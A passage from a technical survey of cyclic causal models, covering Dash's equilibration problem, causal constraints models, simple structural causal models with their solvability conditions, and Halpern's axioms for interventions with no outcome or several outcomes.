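Causal ordering also assigns equations to variables differently from the cyclic SCM, so "set the depth to 4" has two meanings. In the SCM, it suspends the equation that balances inflow and outflow. In the causal ordering, it suspends the equation that links depth to pressure, so the pressure stays at 3 even though the water is 4 centimetres deep. Mooij proposes that the modeller name the equation as well as the variable, which settles which meaning is intended. Kalinin (2026), in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, makes a similar proposal for relations such as the gas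 law PV = nRT. He stores the relation without arrows and turns it into a structural equation only when the user names both the variable to fix and the variable to solve for.

### Equilibrating and intervening in different orders

A researcher who measures many tanks at rest, with different faucets and drains, would see only the resting values. The usual practice is to learn a causal graph from such data and apply the do-operator to it. In his doctoral dissertation, *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models* (2003), Dash asked whether this gives the same answer as intervening on the moving system and letting it settle. He returned to the question in *Restructuring Dynamic Causal Systems in Equilibrium* (2005).

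Dash treats equilibrating as an operation on models, like the do-operator. To equilibrate the depth, we replace its rate with zero wherever it occurs, drop the equation that adds up the rate over time, and reassign the remaining equations to the remaining variables. The reassignment causes the trouble. In the moving tank, I − O gives the rate of the depth. After equilibration, this equation becomes I − O = 0, which contains neither the depth nor its rate, so it has to determine the outflow. The outflow's own equation must then determine the pressure, and the pressure's equation must determine the depth, which is the causal ordering above.

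Suppose we now hold the depth at 4, perhaps with a float valve that lets in extra water. We get the correct answer if we intervene before equilibrating. The pressure and outflow equations still hold, so the pressure settles at 4 and the outflow at 8, with the faucet supplying 6 of the 8 litres and the float valve the other 2. If we equilibrate first, we wrongly conclude that the pressure stays at 3 and the outflow at 6, because depth is then the last variable in the ordering and fixing it changes nothing else.

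The table starts from I = 6 and K = 2 and gives both calculations for several actions.

| Action | Equilibrate, then intervene | Intervene, then let the tank settle |
|---|---|---|
| drain size 1 | O = 6, P = 6, D = 6 | the same |
| inflow 8 | O = 8, P = 4, D = 4 | the same |
| depth held at 4 | O = 6, P = 3 | O = 8, P = 4 |
| outflow held at 5 | P = 2.5, D = 2.5 | no resting state: depth rises 1 cm a minute |
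| outflow held at 6 | P = 3, D = 3 | depth stays where it started |
| pressure held at 4 | O = 6, D = 4 | no resting state: depth falls 2 cm a minute |

The fourth row is the most dangerous because someone who relied on the equilibrium graph would expect the water to drop to 2.5 centimetres, but the tank would overflow. Dash proves that a class of models with feedback contains variables like this, whose manipulation makes the system unstable. The cyclic SCM with D = D + I − O agrees with the right-hand column, except that it does not determine the depth when the outflow is held at 6. It gets these cases right because it never reassigns the equations.

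Dash also simulated the bathtub, with an outflow that grows with the square root of pressure, and found that the graph a researcher would learn from data depends on how long the system has had to settle. He made the depth, pressure and outflow adjust at different speeds, stopped the runs at 29 times, and fed 10,000 records from each time to a standard discovery algorithm called PC, repeating this 50 times. At the start, every variable reflects only its own initial value. The arrow from depth to pressure appears once the pressure has settled, followed by the arrows from pressure and drain size to outflow. The arrows rearrange into the equilibrium order only when the depth has settled. PC recovered the four graphs in that sequence, although it recovered none of them exactly between steps 20 and 750.

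Wold doubted that equilibrium relations could be causal mechanisms at all. Dash calls this too simple, because equilibrating the pressure and the outflow causes no problem. Each acts directly on its own rate of change, so setting that rate to zero gives an equation that can be solved for the variable. Depth cannot be treated this way because it affects its own rate only through other variables.

### Intervening and letting go

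In *Intervening and Letting Go*, Weinberger accepts Dash's calculations but rejects the conclusion that the equilibrium graph is defective. Dash assumes that the order of the two operations should not matter. Weinberger replies that each represents a physical action, and that the actions bring the system to rest in different ways. Holding the depth fixed disables the feedback that brings the water to its equilibrium depth, and letting go of the depth restores that feedback.

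Weinberger's own example is a gas in a cylinder with a movable piston. While the piston can move, the weight on it fixes the pressure, and the volume adjusts. Once a pin holds the piston in place, the volume is fixed and the pressure adjusts. The graph for the free piston wrongly predicts what happens when the pin is inserted, and the graph for the pinned piston cannot predict what happens when it is removed. Weinberger concludes that neither graph is better, and that the do-operator reveals only the first failure because the formalism has no matching operator for removing a pin.

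He also distinguishes a shock from a clamp. Tipping an extra litre into the tank is a shock. The depth jumps to 4, then falls back to 3. Holding the depth at 4 is a clamp, and it leads to a new resting state. The do-operator represents a clamp.

Weinberger is right that the equilibrium graph correctly predicts the effects of a new drain or a new faucet setting, and that many users will never want anything else. But he concedes that the graph doesn't show which variables not to intervene on. Someone who has learned it from data could not tell from the graph that they should avoid fixing the outflow at 5. The rate equations, or the cyclic SCM derived from them, contain that information.

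### When the resting state depends on the start

In the fifth row of the table, where the outflow is held at 6, the cyclic SCM still allows every depth, while a particular tank stays at the depth it had when the pump started. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) shows that for some systems this gap between model and system exists even without an intervention, and that no choice of structural equations can close it.

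Their example is an enzyme reaction. A substrate flows in steadily and binds to free enzyme to form a complex, which either falls apart again or releases a product and frees the enzyme. Let S, E and C be the amounts of substrate, free enzyme and complex, and set all the rate constants to 1:

- dS/dt = 1 − SE + C
- dE/dt = −SE + 2C
- dC/dt = SE − 2C

The product forms at rate C and leaves in proportion to its own amount. At equilibrium, C = 1 and SE = 2, which many pairs of S and E satisfy. However, each enzyme molecule is always either free (E) or bound (C), so E + C never changes. If the reaction starts with 2 units of enzyme in total, it settles at E = 1 and S = 2. If it starts with 3, it settles at E = 2 and S = 1.

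To prove that no SCM on the four amounts can represent this, Blom and colleagues hold three of them fixed and let the fourth settle. Holding everything except the substrate fixed gives S = (1 + C)/E, so any SCM that predicts this experiment correctly must have that equation, or an equivalent one, for S. The other three equations are determined in the same way. None of the four equations includes the starting amounts, and together they allow every pair of S and E with SE = 2, whereas the real reaction reaches only one. The proof depends on being able to hold each amount fixed. If nobody can intervene on the complex and the model leaves it out, an SCM for the remaining three amounts works.

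Their alternative is a causal constraints model. It consists of equations, each with a list of the sets of variables that someone can intervene on while the equation still holds. A structural equation is the special case that holds unless someone intervenes on its own variable. For the enzyme, the model adds the constraint that E + C keeps its starting value, which holds unless someone intervenes on E or C. For the tank, we can add the constraint that the depth D keeps its starting value, which holds when someone fixes the outflow but not D. If the outflow is fixed at 6, the model then has one solution for the depth. If it is fixed at 5, there is still no solution, because the balance equation still applies and cannot be satisfied.

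The complex C behaves like the outflow of the tank. Holding C at any value other than 1 leaves no resting state, because S − E then changes at the constant rate 1 − C. If C is held at 1, S − E keeps its starting value. A reaction that starts with S = 3 and E = 2 then settles at S = 2 and E = 1.

A causal constraint can describe a market in which supply equals demand unless someone fixes the price, which suspends the clearing condition much as the public agency did. It can also express a law that holds under every intervention. An SCM of a gas in a fixed volume allows someone to set pressure and temperature to incompatible values, while a causal constraints model that includes the gas law has no solution for those values.

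Blom and colleagues prove that a causal constraints model exists for every system of differential equations with a unique path from each starting point, including after any intervention. This result is limited because their general construction only writes down the resting state for each possible intervention. More useful models are built from the rate equations and conserved quantities such as E + C, but these need further constraints when a system doesn't settle. In the classic model of predators and prey, both populations can rest at positive values, and an SCM has that state as a solution. Unless the populations start there, they oscillate forever. A causal constraints model needs further constraints to capture, for example, that the prey die out if someone holds the number of predators too high. Blom and colleagues also acknowledge that their models lack the intuitive graphs that make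 SCMs easy to read.

### Keeping time in the model

Kalinin, like Bongers and colleagues, attributes such loops to a process in time that the model leaves out. Adding time back to the model is straightforward for the tank but harder for variables with only a few possible values, which may never reach an equilibrium.

In *Cyclic Causal Models with Discrete Variables*, Poole and Crowley consider two true-or-false variables, A and B, that influence each other. When someone sets A, B takes the same value with probability 0.9. When someone sets B, A takes the opposite value with probability 0.9. An SCM would represent these probabilities with independent noise terms that determine how each variable responds to each value of the other. With probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, the noise makes B copy A and makes A take the opposite value from B, whatever their values. No pair of values then satisfies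 both equations. Poole and Crowley prove that independent noise is impossible in any such model unless some of the probabilities are 0 or 1.

Poole and Crowley replace the equations with a process that redraws the variables one after another, each from its probability given the latest values of its causes. The values keep changing, but their frequencies settle down, and Poole and Crowley take these long-run frequencies as the meaning of the model. An intervention fixes one variable and lets the frequencies settle again. This always gives an answer when no probability is 0 or 1, but it requires an order for redrawing the variables, which the graph doesn't specify. For example, a third variable C might be true with probability 0.9 if A and B agree and 0.1 if they differ. With the same causal probabilities, C is true 82% of the time if each round draws A, then B, then C, because B has usually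 just copied A. It is true 18% of the time if each round draws B, then A, then C, because A has usually just contradicted B.

Sometimes the subject matter determines the order in which variables are drawn. Poole and Crowley mention a gambler who cheers when a coin lands heads. Drawing the cheer before the toss would match each cheer with the previous toss. In other cases, such as neighbouring plots of land whose treatments depend on one another, no order is natural and the choice can change the results. Fixing either A or B removes the loop, so the order no longer matters.

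*Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations* (July 2026) keeps time continuous and does not require the system to reach equilibrium. Its variables are whole histories, such as the depth of the tank over the whole period, and random disturbances may act throughout. A perfect intervention replaces a variable's entire history, so one could hold the outflow at 5 for ten minutes and then at 7 for the next ten. In this framework, the tank with its outflow held at 5 has exactly one solution for each starting depth, in which the depth rises by 1 centimetre a minute.

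To guarantee solutions, Philip Boeken and Joris Mooij require that chosen subsets of the equations have a unique solution for any histories of the remaining variables that don't depend on the future. They show that this holds for equations whose rates don't change too abruptly or grow too fast as the state changes, which covers the tank with a fixed drain. Under this condition, they prove a version of the do-calculus, Pearl's rules for answering questions about interventions from observational data and a causal graph. Their version applies to graphs with loops and implies that one variable cannot affect another if no directed path leads from the first to the second.

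The running example is the repressilator, a ring of three genes in the bacterium *E. coli*. Each gene's protein suppresses the next gene, and the protein levels rise and fall in turn, so a model of resting states would miss the behaviour of interest. When the first gene, lacI, is switched off in simulation, the protein of the second, tetR, rises to a high level and suppresses the third, cI.

In the causal graph of the moving tank, pressure and outflow have arrows to themselves because each appears in its own rate equation, while depth has none. In the cyclic equilibrium model, depth has an arrow to itself, and pressure and outflow don't. The moving tank's graph also has an arrow from drain size to outflow. This is correct for the outflow over time, since a smaller drain reduces it for a few minutes. But the arrow doesn't imply that the effect lasts, so finding the outflow an hour later still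 requires working out where the tank settles.

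## Simple models: when every intervention has exactly one outcome

Adding time to a model avoids many of the problems with loops, but it requires knowing how fast each variable responds, which is often unknown. Bongers and colleagues instead keep the static equations and study a class of cyclic models they call simple SCMs. Every perfect intervention on a simple SCM has exactly one outcome, and most of the theory of acyclic models still applies.

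### Six properties that loops can break

Bongers and colleagues list six convenient properties of acyclic SCMs:

1. The model gives exactly one probability distribution over its variables.
2. A perfect intervention on an acyclic model produces another acyclic model.
3. One can hide some of the variables and get an acyclic model of the rest that makes the same predictions. This is marginalisation.
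4. The graph of the smaller model agrees with the projected graph. To draw the projected graph, one takes the full graph and replaces every path through hidden variables with a direct arrow.
5. The graph shows which variables are independent of each other given the values of others. This is a Markov property.
6. The graph shows what causes what, since changing a variable affects only the variables that one can reach from it by following arrows.

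The examples so far violate the first two. The model X = Y, Y = X allows many distributions, and the model X = Y, Y = X + Z, Z = E − X loses its single solution when we intervene on Z.

We cannot hide A in the model A = A + B + C, B = B, C = 0. If we set B to 2 and C to 3, the first equation becomes A = A + 5 and has no solution. If we set B to 2 and C to −2, it becomes A = A and has infinitely many. A model of B and C alone has no equations left to solve once we set both variables, so it always has a solution. It therefore cannot reproduce the original model's lack of a solution when B and C don't add up to zero.

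The fourth and sixth properties fail together in a model with four variables:

- X1 = E
- X2 = 1 if X3 = X1, and X2 = X2 + 1 otherwise
- X3 = X3
- X4 = X3

The equation for X3 allows any value, but the equation for X2 has a solution only when X3 equals X1, so the model has exactly one solution, with X3 = X4 = X1. Setting X1 to 7 makes X4 equal to 7, yet no path leads from X1 to X4, because the arrows between different variables run from X1 to X2, from X3 to X2 and from X3 to X4. X1 affects X4 only because all the equations must hold at once, and the graph does not represent that requirement. Hiding X2 and X3 leaves X1 = E and X4 = X1, whose graph has an arrow from X1 to X4 that the projected graph lacks. Radford Neal had already pointed out in 2000 that an intervention on one variable can affect another even when no path leads from the first to the second.

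The Markov property fails in this model, where the four exogenous variables are independent and normally distributed:

- F = E1
- G = E2
- H = F·J + E3
- J = G·H + E4

F and G are dependent given H and J, but the usual graph criterion, d-separation, implies that they are independent. A more cautious criterion called σ-separation avoids this mistake.

### Solving one part while the rest stays fixed

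All six properties hold when parts of the model meet certain conditions. An SCM is uniquely solvable with respect to a subset of its variables if the equations for that subset have exactly one solution for almost every value of the exogenous variables and for every value of the other endogenous variables.

This is the right condition because setting some variables leaves the equations of the others to be solved. A model can have exactly one solution even when a subset of its equations doesn't, as in the X, Y, Z model. Conversely, in the pair X = Y, Y = X, each equation alone determines its own variable, but the two together don't determine either. We therefore have to check every subset, and an SCM is simple if all of them pass.

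Bongers and colleagues give the model of F, G, H and J as an example of a cyclic SCM that is uniquely solvable with respect to every subset. It does not meet their own definition, which requires a unique solution for every value of the variables outside the subset. The gain around the loop between H and J is F·G. Since F and G are random, their product equals 1 with probability zero, and the model as a whole has one solution almost surely. But under do(F = 1, G = 1), the remaining equations are H = J + E3 and J = H + E4, which have no solution unless E3 and E4 cancel. Restricting F and G to values between −0.9 and 0.9 fixes the example, because the gain then never reaches 1.

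A model can have exactly one outcome under every perfect intervention and still not be simple. Suppose that E is a random number between 0 and 1, that X = 1/2, and that Y = 0 unless X equals E exactly, in which case Y = Y + 1. Whatever constant we set X to, E differs from it with probability one, so Y is 0. The model is not simple because for every E there is one value of X at which Y has no solution. This matters if X is not a constant, since someone who could observe E and copy it into X would leave the equation for Y without a solution. The example is a variation on one that Bongers and colleagues use to show that the order of "for every value" and "almost surely" matters. Halpern had earlier studied the models that have exactly one solution under every intervention, and the next section covers his logic.

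Masses on springs are a physical example of a simple SCM. Take two masses on a line between walls at positions 0 and 3, with three equal springs of natural length 1 connecting wall, mass, mass and wall. Friction brings the masses to rest where the forces balance, at positions Q1 and Q2:

- Q1 = Q2/2
- Q2 = (Q1 + 3)/2

The only solution is Q1 = 1 and Q2 = 2. If we hold the first mass at 1.5, it acts as a wall for the second, which comes to rest at 2.25. An intervention likewise divides a longer chain into shorter chains between walls, each with one resting state.

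### What simple models keep

Bongers and colleagues prove that perfect intervention, marginalisation and the twin operation each turn a simple SCM into another simple SCM. This holds for perfect interventions because the variables they set become constants, and the equations for any subset of the other variables already had exactly one solution, whatever values the remaining variables took.

The twin operation models counterfactuals by giving every endogenous variable a copy with the same mechanism. Both versions depend on the same exogenous variables. One represents what happened, and the other represents what would have happened under a different action. In a simple SCM, the distribution over both versions is unique, so every counterfactual question has one answer.

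If different settings of one variable in a simple SCM give another variable different distributions, the graph has a path of arrows from the first to the second. The converse can fail even without a loop. Let X1 and E2 each be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let X2 = X1·E2. There is an arrow from X1 to X2, but X2 is −1 or 1 with equal probability whichever value we set X1 to, so no experiment that records only distributions would reveal the arrow.

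In an acyclic model where Y doesn't affect X, a difference in Y between setting X and observing it shows that X and Y share an outside influence. This inference isn't valid when X and Y are in a loop. In the market with random disturbances, observing a price of 20 and fixing it there led to different quantities solely because of the loop, since the disturbances of buyers and sellers were independent. Bongers and colleagues know of no simple test for a shared influence between two variables in the same loop.

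Many methods for acyclic models apply to simple SCMs once σ-separation replaces d-separation. These include Pearl's do-calculus and Fast Causal Inference, a standard algorithm for learning graphs from data.

### Hiding variables and the arrow from a variable to itself

To hide a variable, we solve its equation and substitute the result into the others. In the field of crops, W = 10 − R/2 and M = R + W + E2, so hiding the farmer's water gives M = 10 + R/2 + E2. To hide several variables, we solve their equations together, expressing the hidden variables in terms of everything outside the group, then substitute. This works whenever the model is uniquely solvable with respect to the hidden group. Bongers and colleagues prove that the smaller model then agrees with the original on observations, interventions and counterfactuals for the remaining variables. We can hide the variables before or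 after intervening on the others and get the same result. By contrast, Dash's operation of equilibrating a model gave different results depending on whether it came before or after the intervention.

Hiding part of a loop can make a variable depend on itself. If we hide the second mass in the spring example, the equation for the first becomes Q1 = Q1/4 + 3/4. This causes no problem, because we can collect the terms in Q1 and get Q1 = 1. We can solve such an equation for its variable unless the variable's coefficient on the right is exactly 1. If we hide Y in the X, Y, Z model, the equation for X becomes X = X + Z, and X cancels when we try to solve for it. X now has a self-cycle, an arrow from itself to itself. The original model had no self-cycle, but it had a loop between X and Y with gain 1, which hiding Y turns into a self-cycle.

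Bongers and colleagues prove that a variable has a self-cycle exactly when the model is not uniquely solvable with respect to that variable alone. A simple SCM therefore has no self-cycles. We cannot hide a variable with a self-cycle on its own, because its equation has no unique solution to substitute into the others, but it may be possible to hide it together with other variables. In the model of X1 to X4, X3 has a self-cycle and cannot be hidden alone, but X2 and X3 can be hidden together.

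Unique solvability is sufficient for hiding variables, but not necessary. For example, if a variable V has only the equation V = V and affects no other variable, we can drop it without changing any prediction about the others.

### The test for linear models

A linear model with coefficient matrix B is simple if the block of I − B for every subset of the variables has a nonzero determinant. The X, Y, Z model fails in one place:

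| Variables left to solve | Variables someone has set | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | none | 1 |
| X, Y | Z | 0 |
| X, Z | Y | 1 |
| Y, Z | X | 1 |
| any one variable | the other two | 1 |

A model with 20 variables has over a million subsets, but Bongers and colleagues prove that we only need to check single variables and the subsets in which a path of arrows leads from each variable to every other without leaving the subset. If these all have unique solutions, we can solve any other subset piece by piece, as in an acyclic model. For X, Y and Z, the only subsets of more than one variable to check are {X, Y} and the whole model.

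A nonzero determinant doesn't guarantee that a process will reach the solution. The market with gain −2 is simple, for example, but its price diverges. For linear systems, *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) gives the condition for convergence. Repeatedly updating all the variables leads to the solution from every starting point if and only if the spectral radius of B, the largest modulus of its eigenvalues, is below 1.

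Convergence doesn't guarantee simplicity either. Change the last equation of the X, Y, Z model so that the correction responds to Y:

- X = Y
- Y = X + Z
- Z = E − Y

All the eigenvalues of B are now 0, and repeated updating reaches the solution X = Y = E, Z = 0 in at most three steps from any starting values. With E = 1, for example, (0, 0, 0) becomes (0, 0, 1), then (0, 1, 1), then (1, 1, 0), where it stays. But the equations for X and Y are the same as before, so do(Z = 1) still leaves no solution, which shows that fast convergence does not guarantee a solution after an intervention.

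### Contraction

*SCOUT* requires the model to be a contraction, a property that extends from the whole model to all its parts. A model is a contraction if its mechanisms, applied together to any two states, multiply the distance between them by at most a fixed factor κ below 1. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* proves that an SCM with this property is simple if each variable's range is a closed set of real numbers.

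The proof fixes the variables outside a subset and compares two states that differ only inside it. Applying all the mechanisms multiplies the distance between the states by at most κ. The subset's mechanisms produce only some of the resulting coordinates, and the distance in those coordinates is never larger than the distance in all of them. So the subset's mechanisms also form a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem gives exactly one solution. This argument doesn't work with the spectral radius, because a block can have larger eigenvalues than the whole matrix.

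Contraction is easy to impose on a model but excludes many simple SCMs, including the market with gain −2. It also depends on the units of the variables. In the version of the market with P = 50 − Q/2 and Q = 10 + P, a change of 1 in the price changes the quantity by 1, so the mechanisms are not a contraction. If the economist measures quantity in units one and a half times as large, the coefficients of Q and P become −3/4 and 2/3 and the mechanisms are a contraction, although the model is simple with either unit.

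### Soft interventions can leave the class

Bongers and colleagues restrict themselves to perfect interventions, though they say that other kinds are at least as relevant. A perfect intervention cuts a loop, but a soft intervention can leave the loop in place and change its gain, so simplicity does not guarantee that a soft intervention has exactly one outcome.

The model X = Y, Y = −X is simple, since the gain is −1 and the determinant is 2. An intervention that reverses the response of X changes the equations to X = −Y and Y = −X. The gain becomes 1 and the determinant 0, and every pair of opposite numbers is a solution. If the intervention also adds 1 to X, substitution gives X = X + 1, which has no solution. Perfect interventions on the original model always leave exactly one solution.

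Rescaling leaves this model without a solution only when the factor is exactly −1, but factors close to −1 also cause problems. With X = aY + 1 and Y = −X, the solution is X = 1/(1 + a), which is 1/2 when a = 1 but 100 when a = −0.99. When a is close to −1, a small error in estimating the intervention becomes a large error in the predicted outcome.

*Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* gives a condition that prevents this. A shift-scale intervention replaces a mechanism f by a·f + b. If the original mechanisms form a contraction and every factor satisfies |a| ≤ 1, the intervened model and its twin are also contractions, so every counterfactual has one distribution. This holds because multiplying by such a factor cannot increase the distance between two values, and adding b to both leaves it unchanged. The theorem doesn't cover the model X = Y, Y = −X, which is not a contraction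 even before an intervention.

The limit on a is stricter than necessary. One of the paper's motivating questions is what would happen if everyone received 20% more of a drug, which is a factor of 1.2. The theorem does not cover this case, but the same argument works if κ is less than about 0.83, because scaling by 1.2 raises the constant to at most 1.2κ, which is still below 1.

Other soft interventions replace a mechanism with an entirely new one. *SCOUT* uses one neural network for the original mechanisms and another for the altered ones, and keeps both contractive. It must also assume that the equations can be solved in each experiment, because combining mechanisms from two contractions doesn't always give a contraction. For example, suppose one model sets X to the average of Y and Z, with Y and Z constant. Another sets Y to the average of X and Z, and Z to the average of X and Y, with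 X constant. Both are contractions in Euclidean distance, with contraction constants of about 0.71 and 0.87. An experiment that takes the mechanism of X from the first model and those of Y and Z from the second makes each variable the average of the other two, so any three equal numbers are a solution.

### Which systems the class leaves out

The market model of Bongers and colleagues is not simple. In it, the price P rises whenever demand D exceeds supply S, so at equilibrium P = P + D − S, and the price has a self-cycle. With D = 100 − 2P and S = 10 + P, six of the seven subsets pass the linear test, and only the price on its own fails. The failure matters only when an intervention fixes both D and S and leaves the price free. If D and S are then unequal, the price never stops moving, and if they are equal, every price is an equilibrium.

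An economist who doesn't plan to do this loses little by using the model. Most of the theorems require unique solvability only for the subset in question, so the economist can, for example, hide demand and price together. Bongers and colleagues also use this model to answer a counterfactual question. Suppose an agency set supply at 30 one day and the price was 36. Buyers must have wanted 2 units more than usual, so the price that day would have been 31 if supply had been 40.

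The tank model is not simple because its depth has a self-cycle. Adding a leak through the wall, however small, makes the model simple. If water leaks out at a rate of one thousandth of the depth, holding the outflow at 5 litres with an inflow of 6 gives exactly one resting depth, 1,000 centimetres. A real tank would overflow long before reaching that depth, just as the tank without a leak did. A simple SCM always has an outcome, but that outcome may lie far outside the range in which its equations are accurate.

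The most serious limitation of simple models is that they exclude systems that really have several resting states. Two genes that suppress each other can settle with either one active. The enzyme reaction rests at different points depending on how much enzyme it started with. Adding a small leak to an equation does not in general remove such states, and a model that allowed only one would be wrong.

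*Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* (2025) studies a wider class, which includes models that have one solution only on average. In its example, X1 and X2 are each 0 or 1. X1 copies X2, while X2 copies X1 when an outside variable U is 0 and takes the opposite value when U is 1. There are two solutions when U is 0 and none when U is 1, so the average is one if both values of U are equally likely. An average of one is a poor substitute for a unique outcome, since the model gives no prediction when U is 1. For the genes and the enzyme, we need a way to reason about several outcomes of the same intervention.

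## Halpern's logic for interventions with no outcome or several

In *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (2000), Halpern gives a logic for working out what follows from a causal model, even one with no solution or several. The logic has a formal language for statements about interventions and a short list of axioms from which one can prove every statement that holds in all models of a given kind. He started from rules that David Galles and Judea Pearl had found for models with exactly one solution.

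### Galles and Pearl's rules

Galles and Pearl (1997), in *Axioms of causal relevance*, allow loops but assume that the equations have exactly one solution for every value of the exogenous variables, before and after any intervention. This excludes a model in which X is true exactly when Y or U is true, and Y is true exactly when X or U is true, because when U is false, X and Y can both be true or both be false. They defend the assumption by treating the model as a physical system at equilibrium, which they argue can be in only one state if the exogenous variables include everything relevant. If a model has several equilibria, they argue, it omits something the modeller could add, such as the system's previous state.

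Write Y_x for the value of Y under do(X = x), and Y_xw for its value under do(X = x, W = w). The exogenous variables have fixed values throughout, which Halpern calls a context. X may stand for several variables or for none. The three main rules are:

- Effectiveness: X_xw = x. A variable that someone sets to x has the value x. If the farmer in the field example adds no water, then W = 0.
- Composition: if W_x = w and Y_x = y, then Y_xw = y. Forcing a variable to take the value it already has changes nothing else. In the week when the farmer adds 8 units of water and the moisture is 13, do(W = 8) also gives a moisture of 13.
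- Reversibility: if Y_xw = y and W_xy = w, then Y_x = y. In the market where P = Q − 10 and Q = 100 − 2P, holding the price at 30 gives a quantity of 40, and holding the quantity at 40 gives a price of 30. The market left alone must then rest at 30 and 40.

Rules like these let a researcher reason from experiments without knowing the equations. Galles and Pearl imagine that a rat's diet has no effect on its tumours while its exercise is held constant, and that exercise has no effect while its diet is held constant. If the system is deterministic, it follows by composition that changing only the diet has no effect, even if the rat then exercises more or less. Suppose the rat chooses exercise e on diet d, and exercise e′ on diet d′. By composition, its tumours grow the same on diet d as they would with both d and e fixed. Changing the diet to d′ while the exercise stays fixed at e makes no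 difference, and neither does then changing the exercise to e′ while the diet stays fixed at d′. By composition again, the growth with d′ and e′ fixed is the same as the growth on diet d′ alone.

Reversibility is the least obvious rule, and Halpern's proof shows why it needs unique solutions. Suppose that do(W = w) gives Y = y and do(Y = y) gives W = w. Both outcomes satisfy the equations that remain after setting both W = w and Y = y. Those equations have only one solution, so the two outcomes are the same. This outcome satisfies the equation for Y, which the first intervention left in place, the equation for W, which the second left in place, and all the others. It is therefore the solution of the original model.

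Reversibility leads to a contradiction when solutions are not unique. In the model X = Y, Y = X with values 0 and 1, do(X = 0) gives Y = 0 and do(Y = 0) gives X = 0, so reversibility implies that X is 0 when nobody intervenes. The same reasoning with 1 implies that X is 1. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) describes reversibility as the property that prevents feedback loops from producing multiple solutions.

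### Three classes and a hidden loop

Halpern considers three classes of model, each containing the one before: acyclic models, models with exactly one solution in every context under every intervention, and all models. He assumes finitely many variables and, for most results, finitely many values. Under these assumptions, models in the second class are simple SCMs, though Halpern requires a solution in every context and the definition of simple SCMs requires one only in almost every context.

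A further axiom separates acyclic models from the rest. Halpern says that Y affects Z, written Y ⇝ Z, if there is some context and some setting of other variables in which an intervention on Y changes Z. The axiom, which he calls recursiveness in the logicians' sense of acyclicity, is

(X0 ⇝ X1 and X1 ⇝ X2 and … and Xk−1 ⇝ Xk) implies not (Xk ⇝ X0).

In the field, rain affects the farmer's watering and the watering affects the moisture, so the moisture can't affect the rain. It might seem enough to require that no two variables affect each other. Halpern shows that it isn't, with a loop of three variables that take the values 0, 1 and 2. With the variables renamed, the equations are:

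- B = 2 if A = 1, and B = 0 otherwise
- C = 2 if B = 1, and C = 0 otherwise
- A = 2 if C = 1, and A = 0 otherwise

No equation produces a 1, and each variable responds only to a 1, so all three are 0 without an intervention. Setting A to 1 makes B equal 2 and leaves C at 0, so the effect stops at B. Every intervention has exactly one outcome.

A affects B, B affects C and C affects A. But B can't affect A, because the only route is through C, and changing B only moves C between 0 and 2, and A has the same value in both cases. Holding C fixed blocks the route. The same is true of the other pairs, so no two variables affect each other in both directions. The axiom for pairs therefore holds in this model, but the axiom for three variables fails. A similar loop of any length satisfies the axioms for all shorter loops, so Halpern needs a separate axiom for each length.

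Galles and Pearl proved that their rules are complete, meaning sufficient to derive every valid statement, for models whose variables follow a known causal order. *Team semantics for interventionist counterfactuals and causal dependence* (2017) notes that their result also requires each variable to have finitely many values. Galles and Pearl's language joins statements such as Y_x = y only with "and". Halpern points out that two of their own axioms need "or" and "not", so proofs in their system have to use formulas outside the language.

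Halpern adds these connectives and obtains a complete axiom system for models with unique solutions. It consists of effectiveness, composition, reversibility, ordinary propositional logic and two axioms that give each variable exactly one value. For acyclic models, recursiveness replaces reversibility, which follows from recursiveness and composition.

### All solutions and some solution

When there may be several solutions, "Y is 1 after the intervention" could mean that Y is 1 in all of them or in at least one. Halpern writes [do(X = x)] φ if φ holds in all solutions after the intervention, and ⟨do(X = x)⟩ φ if φ holds in some solution. The model X = Y, Y = X with values 0 and 1 has the solutions (0, 0) and (1, 1), so without an intervention the two operators give different answers:

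| Claim | True in all solutions? | True in some solution? |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | no | yes |
| X = 1 | no | yes |
| X = 0 or X = 1 | yes | yes |
| X = 0 and Y = 1 | no | no |

In the third row, every solution has X = 0 or X = 1, but it is false that every solution has X = 0 and false that every solution has X = 1. An "or" statement can therefore hold in all solutions when neither of its parts does. Similarly, denying that X is 0 in all solutions doesn't imply that X is nonzero in all of them. With unique solutions, the two operators agree, so statements of the form Y_x = y are enough. In the unrestricted class, a modeller needs to say directly that a solution with a given property exists.

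A statement about all solutions is true when there are none, because no solution contradicts it. In the cyclic model of the water tank, holding the outflow at 5 leaves no solution. It is then true both that the tank is empty in all solutions and that the water is a metre deep in all solutions, while the real tank is filling up. If a causal claim means only that the effect holds in all solutions, an intervention with no solution would cause every possible effect. Halpern's language avoids this by combining two statements, that some solution exists and that Y = y in all solutions.

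Composition, read as a claim about all solutions, can fail when a model has no solution, although Halpern remarks that it remains valid for all models. For example, the equations X = 1 − Y and Y = X, with values 0 and 1, have no solution, so it is vacuously true that all their solutions have X = 0 and Y = 1. Composition would then imply that do(X = 0) gives Y = 1, but the intervention gives Y = 0. The mistake doesn't affect his completeness theorem, because the axiom he uses there is stated for some solution, not all solutions.

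### The axioms without unique solutions

Effectiveness and recursiveness keep their form in the richer language, while four other axioms change:

| Axiom | With unique solutions | For all models |
|---|---|---|
| One value at most | X can't be x in all solutions and also x′ in all solutions | in each solution, X doesn't have two values |
| One value at least | there is a value that X has in all solutions | in each solution, X has some value |
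| Composition | if W = w and Y = y, then do(W = w) leaves Y = y | a solution with W = w is still a solution after do(W = w) |
| Reversibility | if do(W = w) gives Y = y and do(Y = y) gives W = w, then Y = y | if the same assignment is a solution after do(W = w) and after do(Y = y), it is a solution without either |

The new form of reversibility requires the two solutions to agree on all the variables. To see why, take the model V1 = V2, V2 = V1, Y = V1 and W = 1 − V1, where each variable is 0 or 1. After do(W = 1), one solution has Y = 1 and V1 = 1. After do(Y = 1), one solution has W = 1 and V1 = 0. The original model has no solution with Y = W = 1, since its equations make Y and W different.

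Halpern also adds an axiom that once an intervention sets every variable but one, the last has exactly one value, which holds because each mechanism is a function. The remaining additions are two standard principles for reasoning about "all" and one that keeps different contexts separate. He proves that the resulting system is complete for the unrestricted class. Adding an axiom that every intervention has exactly one solution gives a complete system for the second class, and adding recursiveness to that gives one for acyclic models.

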